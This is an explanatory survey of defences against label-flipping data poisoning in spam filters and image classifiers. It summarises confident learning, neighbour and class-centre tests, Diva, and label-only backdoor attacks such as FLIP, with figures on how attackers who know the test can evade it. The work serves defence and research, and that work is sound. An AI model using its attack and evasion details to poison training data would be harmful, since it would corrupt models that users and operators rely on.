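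The tests used a linear classifier on three datasets: breast cancer diagnoses, handwritten ones and sevens, and the Spambase collection of emails. Each training set had 100 examples, and the results are averages over ten random splits. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. With the defence, the error rate was close to its level on clean data for cancer and emails and slightly higher for digits. Without an attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

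The defence worked even though it took its neighbours from the attacked data, because this attack tends to flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where flips do the most damage and most neighbours have correct labels. Paudice and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the defence or coordinate their flips, and left both for future work. The operator also had 100 trusted examples for choosing k, as many as there were in the training set, and few mail operators could check that proportion of their data.

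On the cancer data, a larger k protected better when the attacker had flipped many labels, while a smaller k was slightly better when there were few flips or none. Raising η left more correct labels in place, but also more false ones.

### Scores from a classifier's predictions

A classifier's probabilities provide another way to test a label. The most common score is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the submitted label. The loss is 0.5 when that probability is 0.6 and rises to 3.0 when it is 0.05.

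The margin is the classifier's highest raw score for any other class minus its raw score for the submitted one. Loss and margin rank examples identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose the submitted label has a probability of 0.3, which gives a loss of 1.2 however the remaining 0.7 is divided. If one other class has all of it, the margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the label looks doubtful. If seven other classes have 0.1 each, the margin is −1.1, because the submitted label is the most likely.

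An operator without past data whose labels have been checked has no reference classifier and has to train a model on the labels under test. A neural network trained for long enough can memorise those labels, and it then gives wrong labels high probabilities too. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the batch into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others.

Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, observed that mislabelled examples tend to have a higher loss in the first few passes through the data, because correctly labelled examples are more regular and dominate the model's updates. Their method repeatedly sets aside the examples with the highest loss and estimates how much each would change a model trained on the cleanest examples. It stops before the model starts to memorise errors, then trains a second classifier to judge the remaining uncertain cases.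 On 15 datasets, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was on average 14% higher than Cleanlab's, a software package for confident learning.

### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong, as well as which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set it out in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the submitted labels and a set of predicted probabilities, and works as follows:

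1. Use cross-validation to predict every example's class probabilities with a model that has not seen its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. Leave the example out of the count if no class qualifies.
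4. Count the examples for each combination of submitted label and likely class, then scale the counts so that they add up to the number of examples with each label.
5. Flag every example whose likely class differs from its label. Alternatively, use the scaled counts as quotas and flag that many examples in each class, starting with those whose submitted label has the lowest probability.

Batch C shows how this works. The attacker flipped 500 of the 2,000 spam messages to good and 500 of the 8,000 good messages to spam. Assume that the attacker chose them at random and that the model learns the labels' frequencies perfectly. It then gives each spam message a 75% probability of the label "spam" and each good message a 93.75% probability of the label "good". The threshold for spam is the average over the 2,000 messages labelled spam:

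(1,500 × 0.75 + 500 × 0.0625) / 2,000 ≈ 0.58

The threshold for good mail is about 0.89. Each spam message has a 75% probability of "spam", which is above 0.58, and each good message has a 93.75% probability of "good", which is above 0.89. The method therefore recovers the true class of every message:

| | Likely spam | Likely good |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spam | 1,500 | 500 |
| Labelled good | 500 | 7,500 |

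All 1,000 wrong labels, which the tests of the overall mix missed, are in the two cells where label and likely class differ.

Real predictions are less exact, so the model might give one of the mislabelled good messages only an 85% probability of being good. That message would fall below the threshold, and the method would leave it out. Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the method finds every error if no prediction is wrong by enough to cross a threshold and each label is more common in its own class than in any other. Using a separate threshold for each class helps when a model is overconfident about one class, because that class's threshold rises too.

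The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class, which isn't the case for the attack in batch B. Every newsletter is labelled spam, so a model trained on the batch learns that newsletters are spam. The method then counts 3,000 likely spam messages and flags nothing. If the method used a reference classifier's predictions instead, many of the newsletters would look like good mail again.

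Honest mistakes can be just as systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, traced many errors to unspecified category boundaries, which made the errors recur in the same direction throughout the data. A model trained on the labels learned the wrong convention and applied it with high confidence. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

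Northcutt and colleagues found that, when errors were random, the method caught most wrong labels but also flagged many correct ones. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the default version found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The lower figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the correct labels. At the same rates, in a batch with 2% of labels wrong, about one in seven flagged labels would be wrong. The real share would probably be higher, because a cleaner batch would also train a better model.

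They also ran it on ImageNet, a large image collection whose labels many researchers had presumed correct. When people checked 500 of the flagged images, they found problems with 58%, including images that fitted several classes and classes that overlapped. On Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, most of the top flags were reasonable, but the simple text model misread sarcasm. Removing flagged reviews before training raised test accuracy from 84.4% to about 90%. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary reviews, because the training set contained extra examples that the method had already flagged, which raised the estimated share of wrong labels from under 4% to 24%.

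### How recent detectors compare

Simpler scores do better in newer tests. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared detectors that learn only from the labels being tested in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so the share of errors it missed equals the share of its flags that fell on correct labels, and one percentage describes both.

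The strongest all-round method was a new combination that averages the model's probabilities over all passes through the training data and takes the margin of the average. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels missed by this method, by the loss after the last pass, and by a version of confident learning that uses cross-validation and a quota for each class.

| Data | Labels wrong | Final loss | Averaged margin | Confident learning |
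|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 13.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, crowd workers' errors | 9% | 33.9 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, crowd workers' errors | 40% | 15.8 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Clothing photographs | 38% | 32.3 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| Food photographs | 19% | 43.8 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

Real errors were generally harder to find than random ones. On the food photographs, even the averaged margin missed more than a third of the real errors. A detector's results on random flips are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on user labels.

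Cross-validation usually wasn't worth the extra training. Loss and margin could both work well with a single model trained on the whole dataset, as long as training stopped before the model memorised too many wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues suggest that splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples, and that scores from different models may not be comparable. Cross-validation did improve scores taken at a single point in training on three datasets where the model had memorised wrong labels.

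None of the detectors work well once wrong labels outnumber correct ones. In one class of the clothing data, 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right, and most detectors performed no better than chance. An operator with a reference classifier is better off, but this benchmark doesn't show by how much, because it left out methods that rely on outside models.

### Ratings and category trees

Between "spam" and "good" there is only one possible disagreement. Ratings have an order, so an operator can also measure how far apart two labels are. Suppose a model predicts these probabilities for a film rating:

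| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A one-star rating and a two-star rating have the same loss, because the model gives each a probability of 0.05. The average distance from the submitted rating distinguishes them:

average distance = Σ (probability of each rating) × |that rating − submitted rating|

This distance is 3.15 stars for a one-star rating, 2.25 for a two-star rating and 0.85 for a four-star rating. A limit of 2.5 stars would flag only the one-star rating. Small disagreements are often not errors. Northcutt and colleagues left two-star and four-star reviews out of their experiment because people can't reliably distinguish them from one-star and five-star reviews.

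The operator can also compare a user's rating with their earlier rating of the same item. If a user changes a film's rating from five stars to one, the distance is four, whatever a model would predict. People do change their minds, so the change is a reason to check the rating but doesn't prove that it is false.

In a tree of categories, the distance can be the number of steps between two labels. A category is one step from its parent and two from another child of the same parent. In ImageNet, confident learning flagged 645 images labelled "projectile" as likely missiles and 539 labelled "tub" as likely bathtubs. A bathtub is a tub, so the label is vague but not false, and the distance is one step. A content-moderation team could accept such labels and send reviewers only those in a distant branch, such as "advertising" on a threat.

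A limit on distance doesn't stop small, coordinated changes. An attacker who lowers 1,000 of 10,000 ratings by one star reduces the average by 0.1 stars, and each changed rating may look plausible.

### Correcting scores for a new class mix

All these tests can flag correct labels when the class mix changes. The remedy is to adjust each message's probabilities for the new mix, as the likelihood method does. If p is the old probability that a message is spam, the new one is

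p′ = w(spam) p / (w(spam) p + w(good) (1 − p))

where w is again the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. In batch A, a message with an old probability of 0.40 now has

p′ = (1.5 × 0.40) / (1.5 × 0.40 + 0.875 × 0.60) = 0.600 / 1.125 ≈ 0.53

The message used to be more likely good than spam, and now it is more likely spam. If the operator flags every label with a probability below 0.5, the uncorrected test flags an honest spam report on this message and the corrected test accepts it. The same happens to any message with an old spam probability between about 0.37 and 0.5. The correction has little effect on clear cases, such as a probability of 0.01, which becomes 0.017.

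Neighbour scores from checked history need the same correction. If 8 of a message's 20 neighbours are spam, a spam label scores 12/20, or 0.60. Counting each spam neighbour as 1.5 and each good one as 0.875 lowers the score to 10.5/22.5, or 0.47, and the label passes. The likelihood ratio in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* doesn't change under pure label shift, because it depends only on the examples within each class, but its threshold should change. To flag a spam label whenever good is the more probable class, the operator would set the threshold at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, when 20% of mail is spam, and at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, when 30% is.

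Without the correction, mistaken flags increase in the growing class. The reference classifier from the earlier example misses 10% of spam, so it would flag 200 correct spam labels in a normal week and 300 in batch A. If the operator discarded those examples, the new filter would train without the spam that the classifier fails to recognise.

The ratios w should come from an estimate of the class mix that doesn't use the submitted labels, such as BBSE or the likelihood method. If the operator used batch B's submitted spam share of 30% instead of the estimated 20%, the attacker's own labels would loosen the test: a falsely reported newsletter's spam probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.53, and its label would pass. Like the likelihood method, the correction assumes pure label shift and calibrated probabilities.

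### Rare classes and hard examples

Classifiers are often underconfident about rare classes, even when the class mix is stable, so correct labels in those classes can look suspicious. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with text messages that simple keyword rules had labelled. About 90% of the messages were legitimate. The five that an uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspicious were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two phone offers that the rules had wrongly labelled legitimate.

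They then tested four detectors on 19 datasets. Without calibration, the detectors flagged disproportionately many examples from rare classes. Calibration made them flag rare and common classes at about the same rate, and classifiers trained on the remaining data performed better. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off once there were hundreds. Calibrating on checked labels worked best, but calibrating on noisy labels was no worse on average than not calibrating.

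Even after calibration, some correct labels have a high distance because the example is unusual or lies where two classes overlap. Deng and colleagues noted that such examples can have a high loss early in training, just as wrong labels do. Gray mail is a typical case, because similar messages have different labels, so almost any label differs from those of some neighbours. These are also the most useful examples for training a classifier, so automatically discarding high-scoring examples can do harm.

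User corrections make this problem worse, because users mostly label the filter's mistakes. If the reference classifier made the same mistakes as the filter, it would disagree with every honest correction, and a fixed cut-off would flag them all. The operator can instead compare each score with the scores of past corrections that passed review. Ordinary reports of missed spam would then not be flagged, and the operator could concentrate on reports that are unusual even for corrections.

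## Deliberate label flipping, and how the distance tests fare against it

Distance tests find wrong labels by looking for labels that disagree with those of similar examples or with a classifier's prediction. An attacker's choice of which labels to flip affects how much damage the flips do and how much evidence they leave. Some attackers flip labels at random. Others pick the flips that raise the model's overall error most, relabel examples from one particular class as another, or use labels to plant a hidden rule in the model.

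### Random flips

An attacker can flip labels at random without knowing anything about the model. In the mail example, an attacker who flips a randomly chosen tenth of the labels changes about 200 spam labels to good and 800 good labels to spam, because good mail is four times as common. The submitted spam share rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, so even a count of the labels gives some warning. The spam share stayed the same in batch C only because its attacker flipped equal numbers in each direction.

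Neighbour tests also catch most random flips, because most of a message's neighbours keep their correct labels. An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels can do more damage, and sometimes leave less evidence, by choosing them carefully.

### Flips chosen to raise overall error

Some attackers want the retrained model to make as many mistakes as possible, on any input. Paudice and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind, but their attacker had to retrain the classifier for every candidate flip. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a faster attack and compares it with a gradient attack, which gives the attacker much more freedom.

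At each training step, a program computes a small change to the model's parameters from every example and averages the changes. In distributed training, many participants compute these changes on their own data and a server combines them. A participant who carries out a gradient attack can send the server any change, but one who can only flip labels has fewer options, because each change must come from a real example with one of the permitted labels.

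El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained simple classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and flipping 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable. They also tried combining updates with the median and the trimmed mean, which limit the influence of extreme values. Even then, the damage to a small neural network approached that of Little-is-Enough, an established gradient attack.

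An attacker who flipped a fixed number of labels usually did more damage when there were more to choose from. For example, an attacker who controls the labels of 5,000 emails and flips 500 of them is likely to do more harm than one who controls only 500 and flips them all. Counting only the flipped labels therefore understates the threat from an attacker with many accounts.

The attacker's updates were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% larger than honest ones, so a filter that rejects unusually large updates would miss them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not run neighbour or loss tests on the flipped labels, which may be harder to find than those in the experiments by Paudice and colleagues.

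The attacker in these experiments could also see the model at every training step and choose new flips each time. Someone who reports mail to a filter that retrains weekly has neither advantage. The results show how much damage a very well-informed attacker can do by flipping labels alone, and an ordinary spammer would probably do less.

### Detecting an attack from lost accuracy

A trusted set can reveal this kind of damage, but only after training. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that by then the attack has wasted the victim's computing time. An operator without a trusted set may not notice the damage at all.

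*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents Diva, a system that tries to detect such attacks without any checked labels. Diva gives a single verdict on a whole dataset, based on how attacks and random errors affect a classifier's accuracy. In the experiments, random errors reduced accuracy on the training labels and on clean test data at a similar rate. A successful attack reduced accuracy on clean data but left accuracy on the training labels high.

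Diva works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset and measure its accuracy against the submitted labels.
2. Calculate 27 measures of how difficult the dataset is to classify, such as how much the classes overlap.
3. Use these measures to predict how accurate the classifier would be on clean data. The prediction comes from a regression model that has learned from other datasets in clean, noisy and poisoned versions.
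4. Flag the dataset if the measured accuracy exceeds the predicted accuracy by more than a set limit.

With a measured accuracy of 90% and a tolerance of 5%, for example, the limit is 4.5 percentage points. The prediction's typical error (root mean square) on ten real datasets was about 10 to 12 points, more than twice that limit.

Chang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned case a higher score than a clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Diva's AUROC on the real datasets was 0.76 and 0.78 for two label-flipping attacks. It was only 0.60 for an attack that adds false examples, but that attack failed to harm the classifiers on half the datasets.

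Diva was weakest against attacks that flipped few labels. On synthetic data, with a limit that passed 98% of clean datasets, it flagged 12% of datasets with 5% of their labels flipped and 28% of those with 10% flipped. Chang and colleagues compared it with a simpler test, which applies the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues and flags a dataset if too many labels change. The simpler test flagged 14% and 30%, respectively. Diva did better only when attackers flipped about a fifth of the labels or more, because the simpler test got worse as the neighbours' labels it relies on became unreliable.

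Diva also raised false alarms over honest mistakes, flagging 12% of unattacked datasets when 10% of their labels were randomly wrong and 28% when 20% were. These false alarms make it a poor choice for operators who have a trusted set, since they can measure clean accuracy directly. Diva has been tested only on two-class problems, and it detects attacks by a loss of overall accuracy, which a narrowly aimed attack need not cause.

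### Flips from one class to another

Many attackers want to cause a particular kind of mistake. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to deliver spam and has no reason to make it worse at anything else. The survey cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate made a filter much worse at detecting spam.

An attack on a single sender needs far fewer labels. Suppose a batch of 10,000 messages contains 40 copies of one newsletter, and a rival's accounts report them all as spam. The submitted spam share rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is one standard error and well within ordinary variation. A neighbour test that uses the batch's own labels misses the copies because, as in batch B, they share the same false label. A test against checked history misses them too if the newsletter is new.

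Research on malware detectors has also moved from general damage to chosen targets. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compared several kinds of model on 11,688 Windows malware files from 48 families. Its introduction describes simulated flips in the test set, which would change a model's score but not what it learns, so the comparison is weak evidence about retraining on false labels.

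Later work examined where the labels come from. Developers of malware detectors often take labels from antivirus software, so an attacker who can make that software mislabel a file can also mislead the detector. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studied spoofed labels for Android malware, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied poisoned labels from antivirus engines. The 2026 paper considered two aims: evasion, which makes a detector accept a chosen piece of malware, and defamation, which makes it reject a chosen piece of harmless software. In mail, a spammer who marks their own messages "not spam" is attempting evasion, and the rival publisher in batch B is attempting defamation.

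Before the attack, the antivirus engines and the detectors classified every target correctly. With labels from Microsoft Defender alone, the attack worked on both representative and randomly chosen targets. The attacker added new files to the training data, so the attack is label flipping only in the looser sense used in the NIST report. It is still relevant to operators who buy labels, because even an honest supplier can provide labels that help an attacker.

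### Backdoors made from labels alone

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern across an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost normally, so ordinary accuracy tests reveal little. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels, and a reviewer can look for the altered images.

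*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the training labels. The attack, FLIP, chooses flips whose combined effect on training resembles that of an ordinary backdoor attack. The attacker adds the trigger only later, to the images they want the finished model to misclassify.

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a model trained on CIFAR-10 to classify trucks as deer whenever the trigger was present. The table gives attack success, here the percentage of test images of trucks with the trigger that the model classified as deer. The training set had 50,000 images, so 1,500 flips are 3% of the labels.

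| Labels flipped | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, faint wave pattern | 12.4 | 54.9 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| FLIP, patches in the corners | 28.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| FLIP, three altered pixels | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |
| Random trucks labelled deer, wave pattern | – | – | 7.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 |

With the wave pattern, 500 flips produced 87% attack success and reduced ordinary accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.7%. An attacker who labelled randomly chosen trucks as deer needed 5,000 flips, which is every truck in the training set, to reach 95% attack success. Ordinary accuracy then fell to 83%, which would be easy to notice.

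The attack also worked when the attacker didn't have full knowledge of the operator's system. Flips designed for one network reached 98% attack success on a larger one. With 1,500 flips, attack success was 74% when the attacker knew only 40% of the training images, but 22% when the attacker knew 20%. When the operator retrained only the final layer of a large pre-trained model, attack success was 40%, so pre-training gave some protection but didn't prevent the attack.

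FLIP doesn't try to preserve the label mix. In a version that makes dogs pass as cats, Dey and Islam found that 1,416 of the 1,500 flips were on images of dogs and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so the attack leaves about 6,500 images labelled cat and 3,600 labelled dog. The share of cat labels rises from 10% to 13%, which is far outside sampling error. An operator whose class shares normally vary by two percentage points between batches might still see nothing unusual, and couldn't tell from the class counts which 1,500 labels to remove.

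### Looking inside the poisoned model

Several defences against backdoors first train a model on the suspect labels. They then examine its internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for each example just before it chooses a class. Within each labelled class, they look for examples that differ from the rest:

- **Activation clustering** divides each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect.
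- **Spectral signatures** finds the direction in which a class is most spread out and suspects the examples furthest along it.
- **SPECTRE** first estimates the normal spread of the class by methods that a minority of bad examples can't easily distort, then looks for outliers.

Jha and colleagues tested a clustering defence, a defence based on the direction of greatest spread, and SPECTRE, which two of them had helped to develop. With 1,500 flips and the wave pattern, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time after the clustering defence and 79% after the spread-based defence. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to 1.7%, and they recommended it to practitioners.

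SPECTRE uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how much data to delete, but an operator doesn't know that number. All three defences also rely on a model that has learned from the false labels, and Jha and colleagues had observed that flipped examples move towards their false class in such a model's representation.

### The same test in different feature spaces

Dey and Islam examined both problems in an October 2026 preprint. They repeated FLIP on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, a ResNet-32, and 1,500 flipped labels. With the wave pattern, the truck-to-deer attack succeeded 99.7% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy from about 92.6% to 89.5%. They also tried dog-to-cat, cat-to-dog and car-to-truck attacks. Their defender had no checked labels and didn't know which classes the attacker had chosen.

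They then ran the same neighbour test on the same labels and changed only the feature space. On the dog-to-cat attack, the results were:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same type of network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

These figures compare individual flipped and correct labels, not whole datasets. With features from the poisoned network, the test was little better than guessing. Training had moved the flipped dogs towards the cats to fit the false labels, so most of their neighbours were also labelled cat and the labels seemed right. DINOv2 was trained without the dataset's labels and placed most of the flipped dogs near other dogs, so it was easy to find that their labels disagreed with their neighbours' labels.

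Features from a small image classifier can be suitable for finding wrong labels. A network with the same design as the poisoned one, trained on the same images but with correct labels, gave the best result of all. The poisoned network's features worked less well because it had learned the labels under test.

Dey and Islam treat this network as a control, not a defence, because a defender who had correct labels for all the images would have nothing to check. An operator with a reference classifier is in a better position, because a new batch of false labels can't have distorted that classifier's features. The classifier would probably do worse than the control, which had learned the correct labels of the images being tested.

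The choice of test also mattered, especially near the top of the ranking. Average precision measures how many of the most suspicious labels are wrong, and random guessing would score about 0.03 here. The neighbour test scored 0.35 on the dog-to-cat flip with DINOv2 features, and the class-centre test, with its furthest examples trimmed, scored 0.73. A larger version of DINOv2 raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.87. Neither test scored above 0.05 with features from the poisoned network.

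Using the poisoned model's loss took less compute than running an encoder but was much less selective. To find 90% of the dog-to-cat flips by loss, an operator would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, compared with 2,082 using the class-centre test with DINOv2.

### What deletion costs, and what survives it

To find out whether detection made the model safer, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained it. For the class-centre test, they deleted as many images as the neighbour test flags at a cut-off of 0.5, which doesn't require knowing how many labels are false. For SPECTRE, they deleted 20% of every class. The table gives averages over three training runs.

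| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class-centre test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class-centre test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On truck to deer, both defences practically eliminated the backdoor, and SPECTRE's result was close to the one Jha and colleagues had reported. The main difference was the amount of good data lost. To catch 90% of the flips, the class-centre test deleted 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE deleted 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145.

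SPECTRE becomes much more efficient if the operator knows which class the attacker is targeting. With that knowledge, it caught 83% of the dog-to-cat flips and wrongly flagged 1,739 correct images, which is roughly competitive with the class-centre test. An operator who has received complaints about one class might be able to make a good guess at the target, but Dey and Islam's defender had no such information.

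The older defences still fail when moved to DINOv2 features. On dog to cat, activation clustering's AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. The method divides a class without using the labels, and it depends on a split that the poisoned model itself creates. An independent feature space therefore helps tests that compare an example with its label, but not every method of finding poisoned data.

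Removing the images flagged by the class-centre test also left attack success at about 24% on cat to dog and car to truck, down from 94% and 99% respectively. A model trained only on correct labels classifies about 6% of dog images containing the trigger as cats, so most, but not all, of the remaining 24% on dog to cat comes from the attack. An operator who deleted the flagged images would therefore still release a model with a working backdoor.

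To find out why truck to deer was easier, Dey and Islam counted how many images in each pair of classes could carry the other class's label without the neighbour test flagging them. For truck to deer, the count was zero. For the three harder pairs it was between 72 and 265, but among those, pairs with higher counts did not have stronger attacks after deletion. A link between a zero count and an easier pair is plausible, but it rests on one example, because they trained models for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that had a count of zero.

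Running the encoder took about 8% as long as training the model, and the operator can reuse its features for later tests of the same images. SPECTRE roughly doubles the total time because the operator has to train a model on the suspect labels before training the final one.

### A better score can leave a worse model

Researchers often choose between detectors by AUROC. Dey and Islam compared five tests on the dog-to-cat attack, using DINOv2 features and deleting 2,728 images each time. The tests included confident learning and a variant of the neighbour test that uses the neighbours' similarity as well as their labels.

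| Test | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, with similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class centre, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Class centre | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |

The three tests with the highest AUROC left more than twice as much of the attack in place as the two with the lowest. An operator who chose by AUROC would have picked one of the less safe models.

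AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but deletion removes only the examples at the top. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 labels are false. One test ranks 2,425 correct labels as the most suspicious, followed by all the false ones. Each false label ranks above 95% of the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, yet deleting the top 2,425 examples removes no false labels. Another test puts 90% of the false labels at the very top and scatters the rest at random. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but deleting its top 2,425 examples removes at least 1,350 false labels.

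Average precision is a better guide because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but small differences in it can still mislead. Adding similarity to the neighbour test improved both detection scores, yet attack success was slightly higher on dog to cat and on truck to deer. Trimming the class centres also improved average precision on dog to cat, and again the attack was slightly more successful. These gaps may be chance, since they are only about three points and the trimmed test's result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The gap between confident learning and the class-centre tests is too large to be chance.

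### Attackers who know the test

In the experiments so far, the attacker ignored the defence. Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who knew which test the operator used and tried to evade it, and the ranking of the tests reversed. For dog-to-cat flips, the class-centre test, which had produced the safest models, found only 1.4% of this attacker's flips, while the neighbour test found 58.5%.

Switching to a test that the attacker hadn't prepared for didn't clearly help. When the attacker had prepared for the neighbour test, attack success after deletion was 13.8% with the neighbour test and 15.8% with the class-centre test. When the attacker had prepared for the class-centre test, attack success was 24.2% with the class-centre test and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Deleting the flagged images reduced attack success by only about 4 to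 5 points compared with keeping them.

Attack success was still far below the 94.7% that the unrestricted attack achieved on an undefended model. Avoiding detection had weakened the attack before the operator deleted anything. A distance test can therefore be useful even when it catches few flips, because it limits which flips an informed attacker can make.

Catching more flips brought little extra protection. Against the attacker who had prepared for the class-centre test, one defence caught 45% of the flips and the other 28%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two points. Dey and Islam caution that their simulated attacker was limited, and that a stronger one might do better against either test.

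### How far the results apply

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one type of network and one attack size. Their main results also depend on one trigger, because they couldn't reproduce the attack with the corner patch. Its success rate was 32%, against the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues reported, although Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner instead of all four. They tested deleting suspicious examples, but not relabelling them or giving them less weight.

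They regard the encoder as the most important limitation. DINOv2 was trained without the CIFAR-10 labels, but its training data included many similar images from the web. A simple neighbour classifier using its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Medical scans or satellite pictures might not form such clear groups, so the test could fail even if the attacker had no influence on the features.

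Mail poses a similar problem, because a public text encoder would be independent of users' spam reports but might not separate careful imitations from genuine mail. Before relying on it, an operator could flip some labels in a checked batch, including groups of similar messages, and see how many the test finds. The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest also retraining the filter on the remaining messages, because the test with the best detection score may not be the best choice.

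## Judging the labeller as well as the label

An attacker can choose label flips that each look plausible, but has to submit them through accounts, and each account builds up a record. Suppose an honest user's labels disagree with the reference classifier 10% of the time, an attacker's disagree 40% of the time, and one account in 100 belongs to an attacker. A single disagreement then raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from 1% to about 4%, which isn't enough to act on.

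Now suppose the account has submitted 20 labels and 8 of them disagree. The operator can multiply the ratios for all 20:

(0.4/0.1)⁸ × (0.6/0.9)¹² ≈ 505

The chance that the account belongs to an attacker is now about 84%, although none of the eight labels would have stood out alone. This estimate is reliable only if the rate assumed for honest users is realistic, and that rate may be far above 10% when they are correcting the filter's mistakes.

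### Weighing votes by reliability

When several people label the same message, the operator can compare them with each other. A majority vote counts everyone equally. A better vote gives more weight to reliable labellers. If a message is as likely to be wanted as to be spam, and labellers make their mistakes independently, a labeller with accuracy a adds

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

to the side they choose. These weights are log-odds, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

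Suppose two labellers with an accuracy of 0.9 say that a newsletter is wanted. Each has a weight of 2.20, for a total of 4.39. Five accounts with an estimated accuracy of 0.7 say it is spam. Each has a weight of 0.85, so their total is 4.24 and they lose, although they would have won a majority vote. The newsletter has a 54% chance of being wanted. If a sixth account joins them, their total rises to 5.08 and the newsletter has a 67% chance of being spam.

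*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) calls the general version of this vote Bayesian optimal aggregation. The method requires each labeller's error rates, which the operator can calculate if enough items have known answers.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the error rates from the labels alone. It gives each labeller a confusion matrix, like the one that BBSE uses for a classifier. With two classes, the matrix comes down to two numbers: α, the chance that the labeller calls a spam message spam, and β, the chance that they call a good message good. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the calculation, which is another use of expectation maximisation:

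1. Start with a guess at each message's correct label, such as the majority label.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate every labeller's α and β, along with the overall spam share p.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each message is spam.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The recalculation multiplies the odds for each message:

odds of spam = p/(1 − p) × α/(1 − β) for each "spam" label × (1 − α)/β for each "good" label

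Suppose three users label the same 100 messages. The first user disagrees with both of the others on 30 messages, and the second and third each do so on 5. After the first round, their estimated accuracies are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. If the two classes are equally common and each user errs equally on both, the first user then has a weight of 0.85 and the other two have 2.94 each.

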